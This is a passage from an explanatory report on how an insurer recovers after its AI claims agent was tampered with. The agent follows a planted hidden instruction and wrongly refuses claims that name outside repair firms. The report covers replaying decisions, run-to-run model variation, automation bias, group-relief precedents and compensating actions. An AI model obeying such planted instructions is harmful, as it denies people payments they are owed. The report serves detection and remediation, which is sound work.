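More runs do at least identify nearly all the coin-flip claims. Of the 3,528 among the unaltered decisions, only about 28 would give the same answer in all eight runs. No number of runs can establish what the clean agent would have decided on such a claim, because it had no settled answer. If the clean agent pays a claim in five runs out of eight, it is fair to say that the tampering took away a better-than-even chance of payment. A person should decide those claims on their merits.

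### How much models vary

We can judge whether 3% is realistic by comparing it with results on narrow questions with fixed answers, which get the most stable responses. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested decision models, which choose among set answers and write no text. The least stable of them gave the same answer in all three runs on 92.3% of questions, and four did so on every question. At 3%, the insurer's imagined agent would do so on about 91% of questions, slightly less than the least stable model tested.

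Agents that use tools tend to be less consistent. In Khatchadourian's tests, models hosted by their suppliers reached the same decision in all three trials on 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 agent tasks and found that results varied between runs on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent.

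In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, including customer-service work such as refunds and cancellations. Every model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever the supplier allowed it. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

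Answers may vary even more between runs in hard disputes. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested leading models of the time on 500 questions from real cases. When given the identical question again, the models sometimes picked one party as the winner and sometimes the other.

In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents checked 25 claims about technical datasheets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 in every repeat, but a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, kept the same verdict across repeats on only 13. This was mostly because of a software fault that appeared when the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning turned off, it passed 24 or 25 each time.

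These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the number of runs. Khatchadourian gives the example of a model that picks one answer 90% of the time. Three runs of that model all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time.

So 3% is plausible for a simple check of photographs against a description, but probably too low for a disputed claim that takes several lookups. The insurer can measure its own rate by replaying a few hundred claims from before the window. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses this kind of baseline, counting only verdict changes in excess of a model's normal inconsistency.

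### What removes the variation

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely word.

Answers can still differ at temperature zero. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the last digit. According to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company whose paper Willison (2025) quotes, this affects answers mainly because a server handles many customers' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order of the sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the customer can't control which batch a request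 joins.

A tiny difference usually has no effect, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may differ too. For an agent, the changed word might be part of a database query.

Reusing stored calculations has a similar effect. Servers save work by keeping what they computed for the opening of a prompt and reusing it when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 agent tasks with this feature on and off, sending one request at a time. With it off, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten set-ups. With it on, one small model's output differed from the freshly computed output in 37% of tasks, or 83% when the model's weights were compressed. Most agents that handle claims would use this feature heavily, because every case begins with the same system prompt. However, these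 figures count any difference in the text, and a separate test on mathematics problems found no overall loss of accuracy.

An insurer that runs a model on its own machines can reproduce its outputs exactly by processing claims one at a time, with a fixed random seed and without reusing stored calculations. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model handling one request at a time replayed exactly. Two popular server programs, vLLM and SGLang, also have a mode that adds numbers in the same order however requests are batched.

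That mode can be slow, though speed matters less for an overnight replay than for a live service. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that one request needing it cut a server's output by 56%, because the other ten requests in the batch slowed down too. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks it in fixed-size pieces and redoes only the parts that don't match.

Customers of hosted models have fewer options. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its programming interface, according to its *Model deprecations*, and its newer models already rejected any value but the default.

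The insurer also learns more from running a claim several times with different seeds than from repeating one run exactly. If the clean agent would approve a claim about half the time, exact repetition gives the same decision every time and hides that uncertainty. The original decisions came from a busy server with its usual variation, and a single repeatable answer is only one of those the clean agent might have given.

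### When the model has been retired

Rerunning a case requires the model that made the original decision, and suppliers regularly retire their models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, after which requests to it fail. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, so an insurer that relied on that model and discovered tampering on 5 December would be five days too late to rerun its cases. In June, Anthropic retired both Claude models used in Khatchadourian's tests.

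OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, and will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. Its service for storing reusable prompts is due to close on 30 November. A customer that kept its only copy of a clean prompt there could lose part of the configuration as well as the model.

A retired model may still exist. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company lasts, though this doesn't give customers a right to use them. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so one of them may still offer a version that Anthropic has withdrawn. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. The insurer should ask about access as soon as it suspects tampering, and preferably when the retirement notice arrives.

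Otherwise it has to use a different model, which will disagree with the old one on some claims for reasons unrelated to tampering. If the replacement differed from the old model on 8% of claims from before the window, replaying the whole window would produce about 4,700 false flags, too many for the list to be much use by itself.

The replacement model can still show which group was targeted, because it would disagree with the recorded decision on about 8% of the claims that name no outside firm and about 42% of those that do. The insurer could also run the replacement under both the clean and the tampered instructions to see what the planted text does. But a newer model might recognise the text as an attack and ignore it, as Claude Code did in Check Point's tests, and the instruction would then wrongly appear harmless.

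### Who should judge the flagged claims

Somebody has to decide each flagged claim on its merits, but a claims handler who sees a refusal in the file may simply agree with it. This tendency to rely too heavily on automated output is called automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it in medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 560 assessments, the experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times, or 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice 29 times. The error rate when the advice was wrong is higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right.

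Time pressure didn't make the experts defer to the advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. They had also formed their own view before they saw the advice, so asking a claims handler for a first impression isn't enough protection. The insurer should hide the agent's decision and reasons until the handler's own decision is final.

It is uncertain how strong automation bias would be among claims handlers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online volunteers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing realistic work found a weaker effect or none. An insurer with experienced staff may therefore see less of it.

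The effort needed to reverse a decision can also affect the review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. In many claims departments, a reviewer can confirm a refusal with one click but needs a form, a calculation and a manager's signature to reverse it. The insurer could ask for the same written reasons whether the reviewer confirms or reverses the refusal.

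A second AI model can review decisions faster and more cheaply than a person, but its judgments, like the agent's, can vary between identical runs. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 compare agents in three identical runs, and it picked the same winner all three times in 76.3% of cases.

A model from a different company can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined 84 of the most confident errors made by Jev, a decision model that grades written work. Language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged the same items and repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. The median verdict of several models was no more accurate than the verdict of the best one. Some of Jev's errors may be matters of opinion, because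 many came from items on which the human graders disagreed.

Errors that both models share are less of a problem for the insurer when it is looking for altered decisions than when it is working out what the right decisions were. Without the planted instruction, nothing would lead a second model to refuse claims because they name an outside firm, so comparing its decisions with the originals should reveal most of the altered refusals. But if both models misread a certain kind of invoice, they will both wrongly refuse the claim, and the customer will need a person to notice the mistake.

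It therefore makes sense for machines to run the replay and for people to review the flagged claims and those where the replay's outcome is close to a coin-flip. The insurer should mix in some claims whose correct answer it already knows, including correct refusals, to measure how often the handlers are wrong and to keep them from assuming that every claim they review deserves payment. The handlers should also check a random sample of the claims that the replay did not flag. If they find no altered decisions in a sample of 300, the replay has not failed on a large scale, but nearly 600 altered decisions could still be among the rest.

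## When is individual review abandoned for relief to a whole group?

An insurer with 2,928 flagged claims can have people review each one. If it had hundreds of thousands, or had lost the files, it might have to consider group relief, which means setting aside a whole class of decisions, or compensating the people affected, without judging each case. Massachusetts judges mostly avoided group relief in the Dookhan cases by making prosecutors justify every conviction they wanted to keep. A benefits agency in Michigan, American bank regulators, the UK Parliament and a British financial regulator have faced similar choices since 2013.

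### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment benefit claims. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how it worked. MiDAS compared each person's benefits with the wages that employers reported every quarter. If an employer didn't say which weeks the person had worked, the software spread the pay evenly over all 13 weeks of the quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would then appear to have earned wages while receiving benefits.

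MiDAS next sent the person a questionnaire, sometimes to an old address or an online account that they no longer checked. If no answer arrived within 10 or 14 days, it recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. It also did so for anyone who chose "I needed the money" as the reason for claiming, even if they had denied giving false information. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds. The agency told one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, to repay $7,095 and charged her a penalty of $28,380.

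The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and rechecked 22,427 of them the following year. It found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). These results are the source of the widely reported 93% error rate, which is correct for that first batch but fell as the agency reviewed many more cases. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed.

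| How the agency made the original finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% |

The combined figure of 43,928 reversals comes from SBAM, a small-business association. The two groups are hard to separate because staff could make a fraud finding by following the same decision rules as the software. In the federal lawsuit, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of findings might have been "auto-adjudicated" in the sense that the claimants' lawyers used. An insurer could face the same dispute over a refusal that an employee approved with one click.

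A reversal also didn't mean the person had owed nothing. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The software was wrong about their intentions, which it had no means of assessing.

The agency rechecked all 62,784 cases in less than two years, partly because simple rules settled many of them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in the second stage. In 72% of them, the finding had relied on wages spread evenly over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week record, which many didn't. This was in effect a rebuttable presumption, with the burden of proof on the agency.

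The reviewers also reversed every finding that was based on a failure to answer the questionnaire. Some of the people who didn't answer had probably committed fraud, but their failure to answer wasn't evidence of it. This seemingly individual review therefore included some relief to a whole group.

The agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million but not the cost of the review. Midway through the second stage, only 13% of reversals had led to a refund, often because the agency had never collected the penalty. The first batch had produced $5.4 million for 2,571 people, according to FOX 17 (2016). In Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), US Representative Sander Levin called that a small amount compared with what the state had taken. The fund that held penalties and interest had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million.

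Refunds did not compensate anyone for a bankruptcy or for months of reduced wages, and lawsuits over those losses took much longer. In December 2020 the federal judge refused to let five claimants sue on behalf of all 67,740 people whose cases had involved MiDAS. He saw strong evidence that its procedures were unfair, but the faults had affected people differently. Some never received a notice, some got a confusing one, and some may have known about the accusation all along. He thought a group claim might suit people who were ruled against solely because they had not replied, but he found the claimants in that position to be poor representatives, mainly because they had omitted the lawsuit from their bankruptcy papers. An appeal court later ruled for the agency's supervisors (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

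A separate case in the state courts succeeded. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for breaches of its constitution, and in October 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million. The Michigan Department of Attorney General announced final approval in January 2024 (*Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after the automated findings stopped. CBS News reported that about $6.5 million was for lawyers. More than 3,000 people share the rest, according to Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, so the average payment can be no more than about $4,500.

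### Four million foreclosures

In the United States, mortgage servicers collect payments on home loans and carry out foreclosures. In 2010 it emerged that several servicers might have been signing foreclosure papers improperly. Two bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), ordered 16 servicers to hire consultants to look for borrowers harmed by errors in 2009 and 2010. About 4.4 million borrowers were eligible for the resulting Independent Foreclosure Review.

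*Foreclosure Review* (2014), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the method. Consultants had to review every file in certain high-risk categories, such as completed foreclosures on bankrupt borrowers, and every file that a borrower asked them to check. They also sampled other risky groups. In all, they expected to review more than 739,000 files.

Consultants usually tested for each kind of error separately, so one file could go through several reviews. A consultant might check who owned the loan, whether the fees were allowed, and whether the servicer had foreclosed while still considering easier terms. GAO's earlier report, *Foreclosure Review* (2013), found that regulators caused delays by repeatedly revising their guidance. Borrowers who asked for a review as soon as requests opened waited nearly a year for an update.

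By August 2012, the consultants had cost $1.7 billion. By December, those working for the first servicers to settle had finished about 14% of their files. The consultants expected to charge at least another $2 billion, and OCC staff thought the work would take one to two more years.

These figures imply a total cost of about $5,000 per file. The OCC estimated that 6.5% of borrowers had suffered financial harm and that awards to them would total $1.2 billion, or roughly $4,200 each. Reviewing a file would therefore have cost more than the average award, even if the consultants had opened only the files of people who deserved one. The award understates the loss, however, because it can't cover everything a family suffers when it wrongly loses its home.

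From January 2013, the regulators ended the reviews at 15 of the 16 servicers. The servicers agreed to provide about $3.9 billion in cash and about $6 billion in other help, such as easier loan terms. All but one of the 15 used details already in their computers to sort borrowers into 11 categories, and paid them between $300 and $125,000. The category depended on the kind of harm that might have occurred, whether or not it had. The payment administrator issued 89% of the cheques from the main group in April 2013. Borrowers didn't have to give up their right to sue, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review Final Report* (2019).

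### Was it right to stop?

The regulators argued that the review was delaying help and that borrowers would get more through payments to the whole group. Most of the consultants interviewed for the Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review* accepted that payments were the most effective way to get money to borrowers. GAO tested the size of the deal by applying different error rates to all 4.4 million borrowers. The lowest rate it used, 0.6%, gave $0.3 billion in awards, and the highest rate at any of the servicers, 23.9%, gave $3.7 billion, slightly less than the servicers paid.

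Critics didn't trust the error rates. The servicer with the 23.9% rate had finished 57% of its files, the largest share of any servicer, while some others had finished less than 2%. HuffPost reported that Representative Elijah Cummings had found a document giving error rates of 60% at Bank of America and 21% at PNC. National Mortgage News' *Five Takeaways from GAO's Tough Criticism of Independent Foreclosure Reviews* quoted Representative Maxine Waters as saying that the rates used in the negotiations "had little bearing in fact".

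If all the errors in that document had caused financial harm, the OCC's method would have awarded about $3.1 billion at Bank of America alone, whose share of the cash was $1.1 billion. But the consultants had counted errors in different ways. The Nation's *Foreclosure Review Report Shows That the OCC Continues to Bury Wall Street’s* said that the OCC did not treat missing documents as errors, which would make the error rates too low. Some consultants told the Federal Reserve that they had provisionally counted files with missing documents as errors, which would make the rates too high.

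The servicers also chose and paid the consultants who reviewed the files. According to a news report reproduced in Office of Rep. Maxine Waters' *G.A.O. Report Sees Deeper Bank Flaws in Foreclosures*, the consultants were earning hundreds of millions of dollars in fees while many had barely started on the files. Continuing the reviews would have meant paying the same firms another $2 billion for findings that many people would not have believed.

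EverBank, a small servicer, had finished its initial file reviews before it settled, so the OCC based the bank's payments on the findings. EverBank paid $37 million, more than its share under the formula used for the others. One bank is weak evidence, but some of the others may have paid less than they would have if their reviews had been finished.

The regulators were probably right to stop the reviews in 2013, given how much they had already spent and how little the reviews had achieved. Their mistake was starting hundreds of thousands of complicated reviews in 2011 without first testing the method on a small batch. The consultants later recommended such a pilot.

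### The Post Office and its computer

The British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Software faults made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded this money from sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run the branches, and prosecuted hundreds of them itself. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon.

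English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters could rarely produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. An insurer's claimants would be in the same position if a court presumed that the insurer's AI agent had been working properly.

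In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, a High Court judge ruled that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Individual appeals followed. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal cleared 39 of 42 people and upheld the other three convictions because they had not depended on Horizon's figures. But many others never appealed, some because they wanted nothing more to do with the authorities. By early January 2024 the courts had overturned only 93 convictions, about 30 a year since the first successes in late 2020. At that pace the rest would have taken more than 25 years, and many of those convicted were already old.

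A television drama that month made the delay a national scandal, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as a group. Scotland passed its own Act. The UK Act covers certain offences, such as theft and false accounting, allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 by people working in a post office that used Horizon. Nobody had to show that Horizon had caused the shortfall in their case.

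Lawyers objected that courts, not politicians, should decide who is guilty, and that a future government might use the precedent for worse reasons. Ministers replied that the case was exceptional, but accepted that the Act would clear some guilty people. The Post Office's outside lawyers had advised that most of those who had not yet appealed were probably guilty, although a firm advising the prosecutor was poorly placed to judge. The government required people to sign a statement of innocence before claiming compensation, to reduce payments to guilty people.

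The Act left out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld. Someone who appealed early and lost could therefore remain convicted while a colleague with a similar case who had never appealed was cleared. An organisation that grants group relief late should decide what to do about people who lost under the older, stricter procedure.

People cleared by the Act could accept a fixed £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion across all the Horizon schemes, most of which were for people who were never convicted. The public inquiry reported the following month that slow and adversarial handling had still delayed many claims. In early 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption about computers.

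### Commission on car loans

Car dealers in Britain often arrange the customer's loan and receive a commission from the lender. Under some agreements, the dealer could earn more by raising the customer's interest rate. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders, banned this in 2021. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court rejected most of the legal arguments against undisclosed commission but upheld one customer's claim, partly because the commission was so large.

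Two months later, the FCA proposed a redress scheme for loans made between April 2007 and November 2024. It estimated that 14.2 million agreements, or 44% of the total, had been unfair. If about 85% of eligible customers took part, as the FCA assumed, lenders would pay them £8.2 billion, an average of about £700 per agreement, and spend another £2.8 billion on running the scheme. The running costs would be about £200 per unfair agreement, much less than in the foreclosure review.

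The proposal still required a decision on each loan but reduced it to a few questions. An agreement would count as unfair if the lender had not properly disclosed one of three things: a commission that the dealer could increase, a very high commission, or an exclusive tie between lender and dealer. Most customers would receive the average of the commission and an estimated overcharge, plus interest. The estimate assumed the same percentage reduction in the interest rate for everyone, so no one would have to work out what a particular customer could have negotiated in 2009. Customers whose cases closely resembled the one the Supreme Court upheld would get the whole commission back.

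### What tipped the balance

| | Michigan | Foreclosures | Horizon | Car loans, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 62,784 fraud findings | 4.4 million borrowers | More than 900 convictions | 14.2 million unfair agreements |
| Estimated error rate | 70% | 6.5%, disputed | Unknown | 44% |
| Progress of individual review | Finished in under two years | About 14% of files after some 20 months | 93 convictions overturned by January 2024 | Replaced by standard tests |
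| Reviewer | The agency's own staff | Consultants paid by the servicers | Appeal courts | The lenders |
| Result | Case review, with blanket rules for some groups | Payments to everyone in scope | Convictions quashed by law | Standard formula |

A high error rate doesn't by itself lead to group relief. Michigan kept reviewing individual cases after finding that 93% of the first batch were wrong, while the foreclosure regulators stopped individual review with an estimated error rate of 6.5%. Group relief does undo fewer sound decisions when the error rate is high. It is also easier when reviewers know why the decisions were wrong. Once Michigan had rejected evenly spread wages as evidence of fraud, it could sort thousands of cases by whether they relied on that evidence.

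Cost per file mattered most in the foreclosure review, where it exceeded the average award. In Horizon the problem was time rather than cost, since no one would leave an innocent person convicted to save the price of an appeal. Group relief becomes more attractive when people may die or lose their homes before a reviewer reaches them, even if each review is affordable.

When records are missing, reviewers usually start by applying a presumption. Michigan reversed a finding if the employer had no weekly figures. When a foreclosure servicer lacked the data to categorize a borrower, regulators told it to use the highest-paying category it couldn't rule out. One servicer had to do this for about 74% of its borrowers. Such a rule can give two people with identical cases very different results.

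GAO illustrates this with a hypothetical borrower who was covered by legal protections for military personnel and lost a home, but whose protections were not violated. One servicer would have paid this borrower $125,000, another $3,000 and a third $300. The amount depended on the servicer's data and on whether it had chosen to have consultants check such files.

Distrust of the reviewer is a weaker reason to abandon individual review, because the organisation can often appoint someone else. Drug companies had to do this after the Cetero scandal. But replacing the reviewer takes time, and the foreclosure regulators would have had to restart the review of files that had already cost $1.7 billion.

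### Who pays for group relief

The average foreclosure payment was a little under $900. If the OCC's 6.5% figure was right, more than nine in ten recipients had suffered no financial harm, and the original review would have paid the others about $4,200 on average. The regulators protected some of the worst cases by keeping the full award for the top categories, and about 1,200 people received $125,000. In most other categories, borrowers who had not asked for a review got less than they would have if the review had found an error.

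Even flat payments can be sent in the wrong amount or go unclaimed. The administrator sent about 96,000 cheques for too little and had to send another $45 million the next month. Many people never cashed their cheques. The OCC's *Correcting Foreclosure Practices* (2017) reports that the agency passed about $270 million in unclaimed money to state authorities. The Federal Reserve instead shared its leftover funds among borrowers who had cashed their first cheque.

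The invented insurer's wrongful refusals cost claimants £2.4 million. If it divided that sum equally among all 1,800 people whose refused claims name an outside repair firm, each would receive about £1,333. A family with a £9,000 roof repair would get far too little, while 600 people with invalid claims would receive £800,000 between them.

Individual review is still the better choice for this insurer, but it would not be if the photographs were gone or each file needed several experts, as the foreclosure files did. The insurer could then pay the small claims in full and make a fixed offer on the larger ones. Anyone who thought the offer too low should be able to refuse it and ask for an individual assessment, as in the Horizon scheme.

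## How are wrong decisions put right, and who must be told?

Once the invented insurer knows which 1,200 claims its agent wrongly refused, it can pay them, but payment won't correct the premiums and fraud-database entries that resulted from the refusals. A wrong decision may need several remedies, and some of its effects can't be put right.

### Reverse, decide again or compensate

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by what it would take to undo them. The last column of the table applies these classes to an insurer.

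| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | The agent looks up a policy |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | It adds a false note to a file that no outsider has seen |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | It underpays a claim by £80 |
| Hard to recover | Another person or organisation, or open-ended effort | It pays a stranger, who moves the money abroad |
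| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for it | It sends a medical report to the wrong person |

An action is restorable only if somebody saved the earlier state, the organisation can restore it without outside help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. An insurer's refusal of a claim no longer meets the last condition once the claimant has read the letter, but the insurer can still decide the claim again and compensate the claimant for the delay.

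The classes are easier to define than to apply. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools. Of the 203 that change anything, they marked 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI system's help, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the other 73 tools as harder to undo than first labelled.

Even a successful reversal can do damage. In tests on text files, restoring the saved copy erased a colleague's later edits every time. A more careful method, tested on a database, reversed the agent's change only if the record still held the value the agent had written, so it preserved any newer value.

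The insurer needs the same precaution. If a claims handler has already paid one of the refused claims after a complaint, a program that changed every refusal to "pay" would pay that claim twice. The program should change a refusal only where the agent's decision is still the latest entry, and pass the other claims to a person.

If the right answer is unclear, somebody has to decide the case again, and must first choose which facts and rules to apply. Germany's federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit) tells its staff to apply the law and circumstances of the original date, but to use everything they have learned since, in its instructions on correcting unlawful refusals, *§ 44 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen nicht begünstigenden Verwaltungsakts* (2018). An insurer following this rule would ignore that a policy had lapsed since the refusal, but would consider a surveyor's report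 that arrived a month late.

A fresh decision sometimes comes too late to help. If an employer's agent wrongly rejected an applicant and somebody else now has the job, the employer can't fairly dismiss the person it hired. It can only partly make up for the mistake, by paying the applicant compensation and offering them an interview for the next vacancy.

### Where compensating actions come from

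The idea of a compensating action comes from database research. A database normally locks the records a transaction is using until the transaction finishes. This is fine for a transfer that takes milliseconds, but a job that runs for hours would block other transactions that need the same records. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into steps that each release their records when they finish. The programmer pairs each step with a compensating step that offsets it.

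If all goes well, the database runs steps T₁ to Tₙ. If the job fails after step Tⱼ, the database runs the compensating steps Cⱼ, …, C₁, which offset the completed steps starting with the latest. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. It should then cancel the hotel and the flight.

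The traveller may still lose a cancellation fee. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that compensation doesn't necessarily return data to its original state. It also advises programmers to make every compensating step safe to repeat, because the step may fail halfway. An insurer can do this by giving each refund a unique reference, so its bank rejects a second payment with the same reference.

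Several recent designs apply sagas to AI agents. Perera and colleagues built one that logs every tool call, looks up the paired action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and compensates for later steps before the earlier ones they depended on. On complex problems, it used at most two-thirds as much time and text as recovery planned by a language model.

It would do little for the insurer, however, because recovery starts when the software detects an error during a task, and a refusal under a hidden instruction looks like a task completed successfully. If the software can't find a paired action for a tool, it also assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Sending a letter has no paired action because nobody can unsend it, so the software would treat a refusal letter as harmless.

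Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, instead proposes that organisations classify actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable. An agent would need explicit permission for anything non-compensable. Permission to take an action would also cover compensating for it later, so staff wouldn't need new authority for each refund. Tallam has tested only the core of the design, and admits that current agent software falls furthest short of it on rollback.

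*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation, such as a refund, is a separate operation that has its own dependencies and can fail. Even an authorised refund may not reach a customer who has closed the bank account. *POLAR* (2026) criticises earlier saga-based agents because people can audit the agents' recovery plans only after the software has carried them out. An insurer about to make 1,200 payments should have somebody check the list first.

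### What to do first

The insurer should stop ongoing harm before it knows which decisions were wrong. Besides holding unsent payments and pausing debt collection, it can extend the appeal deadline for everyone in the exposure window, suspend its reports to the fraud database and postpone any policy cancellations that followed a refusal. Most of these pauses do little harm and are easy to lift. Holding payments does more harm because honest claimants are waiting for the money, so that pause should have a short time limit and staff should be able to release urgent payments.

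The next priority is cases that are about to become irreversible or where the harm is severe. For example, a claimant who could lose their home at a court hearing on Thursday should go ahead of everyone whose case can wait longer.

For the remaining cases, the harm caused by each day of delay is a better guide to which to correct first than the size of the claim.

| Claimant's situation | Claim | Cost of each further day |
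|---|---|---|
| The roof is still leaking | £9,000 | £60 of new damage |
| The car is off the road | £1,500 | £40 for a hire car |
| The claimant has already paid for the repair | £12,000 | £2.63 in interest, at 8% a year |

The largest claim can wait longest if the insurer eventually adds the interest. If some claims take longer to settle than others, the insurer can keep the total cost down by dividing each claim's daily cost by the hours of work it needs, then starting with the highest result. If the roof costs £60 a day and needs five hours, and the car costs £40 a day and needs one, the results are £12 and £40, so the car goes first and the roof waits an hour.

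### When the mistake favoured someone

If the hidden instruction had made the agent approve claims it should have refused, the organisation would want its money back, often from people who had done nothing wrong. German law has detailed rules on this for social benefits, which the Bundesagentur für Arbeit explains to its staff in *§ 45 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen begünstigenden Verwaltungsaktes* (2018).

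An authority may not withdraw an unlawful benefit if the recipient relied on it and that reliance outweighs the public interest in withdrawal. Reliance usually outweighs that interest if the recipient has spent the money or made a financial commitment they can't get out of without unreasonable loss. Bavaria's general administrative law (Gesetze Bayern, *BayVwVfG*) protects reliance on cash benefits in a similar way.

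Recipients lose this protection if they obtained the benefit by deception, threats or bribery. They also lose it if they gave false or incomplete information, deliberately or through gross negligence, or if they knew the award was unlawful or failed to realise it through gross negligence. The table shows the usual consequences for a continuing benefit, such as monthly unemployment pay.

| Recipient | Future payments | Money already paid |
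|---|---|---|
| Honest | The authority can stop them within two years of the award, if the public interest outweighs reliance | The recipient keeps it |
| Gave false information, or knew or plainly should have known of the mistake | The authority can normally stop them within ten years | The authority can reclaim it |
| Used deception, threats or bribery | The authority can stop them at any time | The authority can reclaim it |

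If a welfare agency's compromised AI agent approved an ineligible applicant who had answered every question truthfully, that person would normally keep the past payments. Under the instructions, someone who gave correct information may assume the agency applied it correctly. The agency generally bears the burden of proof. Its mistake doesn't automatically protect the recipient, but it can count in the recipient's favour when the agency weighs the competing interests.

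A recipient's protection depends on what they knew when the award was made. The agency therefore can't write to recipients about the tampering and then treat them as dishonest for having kept the money. An applicant who had planted the instruction would have no protection, because they would have known the award was wrong.

The authority must also reclaim money within a year of learning the facts that justify it. In the instructions' example, a man admitted obtaining a year of unemployment benefit by deception, and the agency learned of this on 20 June 2017. Nobody acted until an employee found the file the following May and gave him until 25 June 2018 to respond. The right to withdraw the award expired on 20 June, five days before his deadline. An agency that identifies thousands of dishonest claims but leaves them in a queue could lose its right to reclaim the money in the same way.

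German law makes it much easier to correct mistakes that hurt the recipient. The authority must cancel a wrongful refusal of benefits even after the appeal deadline, and pay up to four years of arrears. According to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the four years are counted back from the start of the year in which the decision is corrected, so a correction on 18 January 2018 covers arrears from 1 January 2014. A procedural fault alone isn't enough, so a refusal by a tampered agent would stand if the applicant had no right to the benefit.

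A private insurer isn't bound by these rules. In England it could normally reclaim money it paid by mistake, even if it had been careless, but a recipient who had changed their position in good faith because of the money would have a defence. The German distinction would still be a sensible policy. The insurer could pursue the people who arranged the tampering, write off most of what honest customers have spent, and stop any payments that haven't yet gone out.

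### Refunds, records and later decisions
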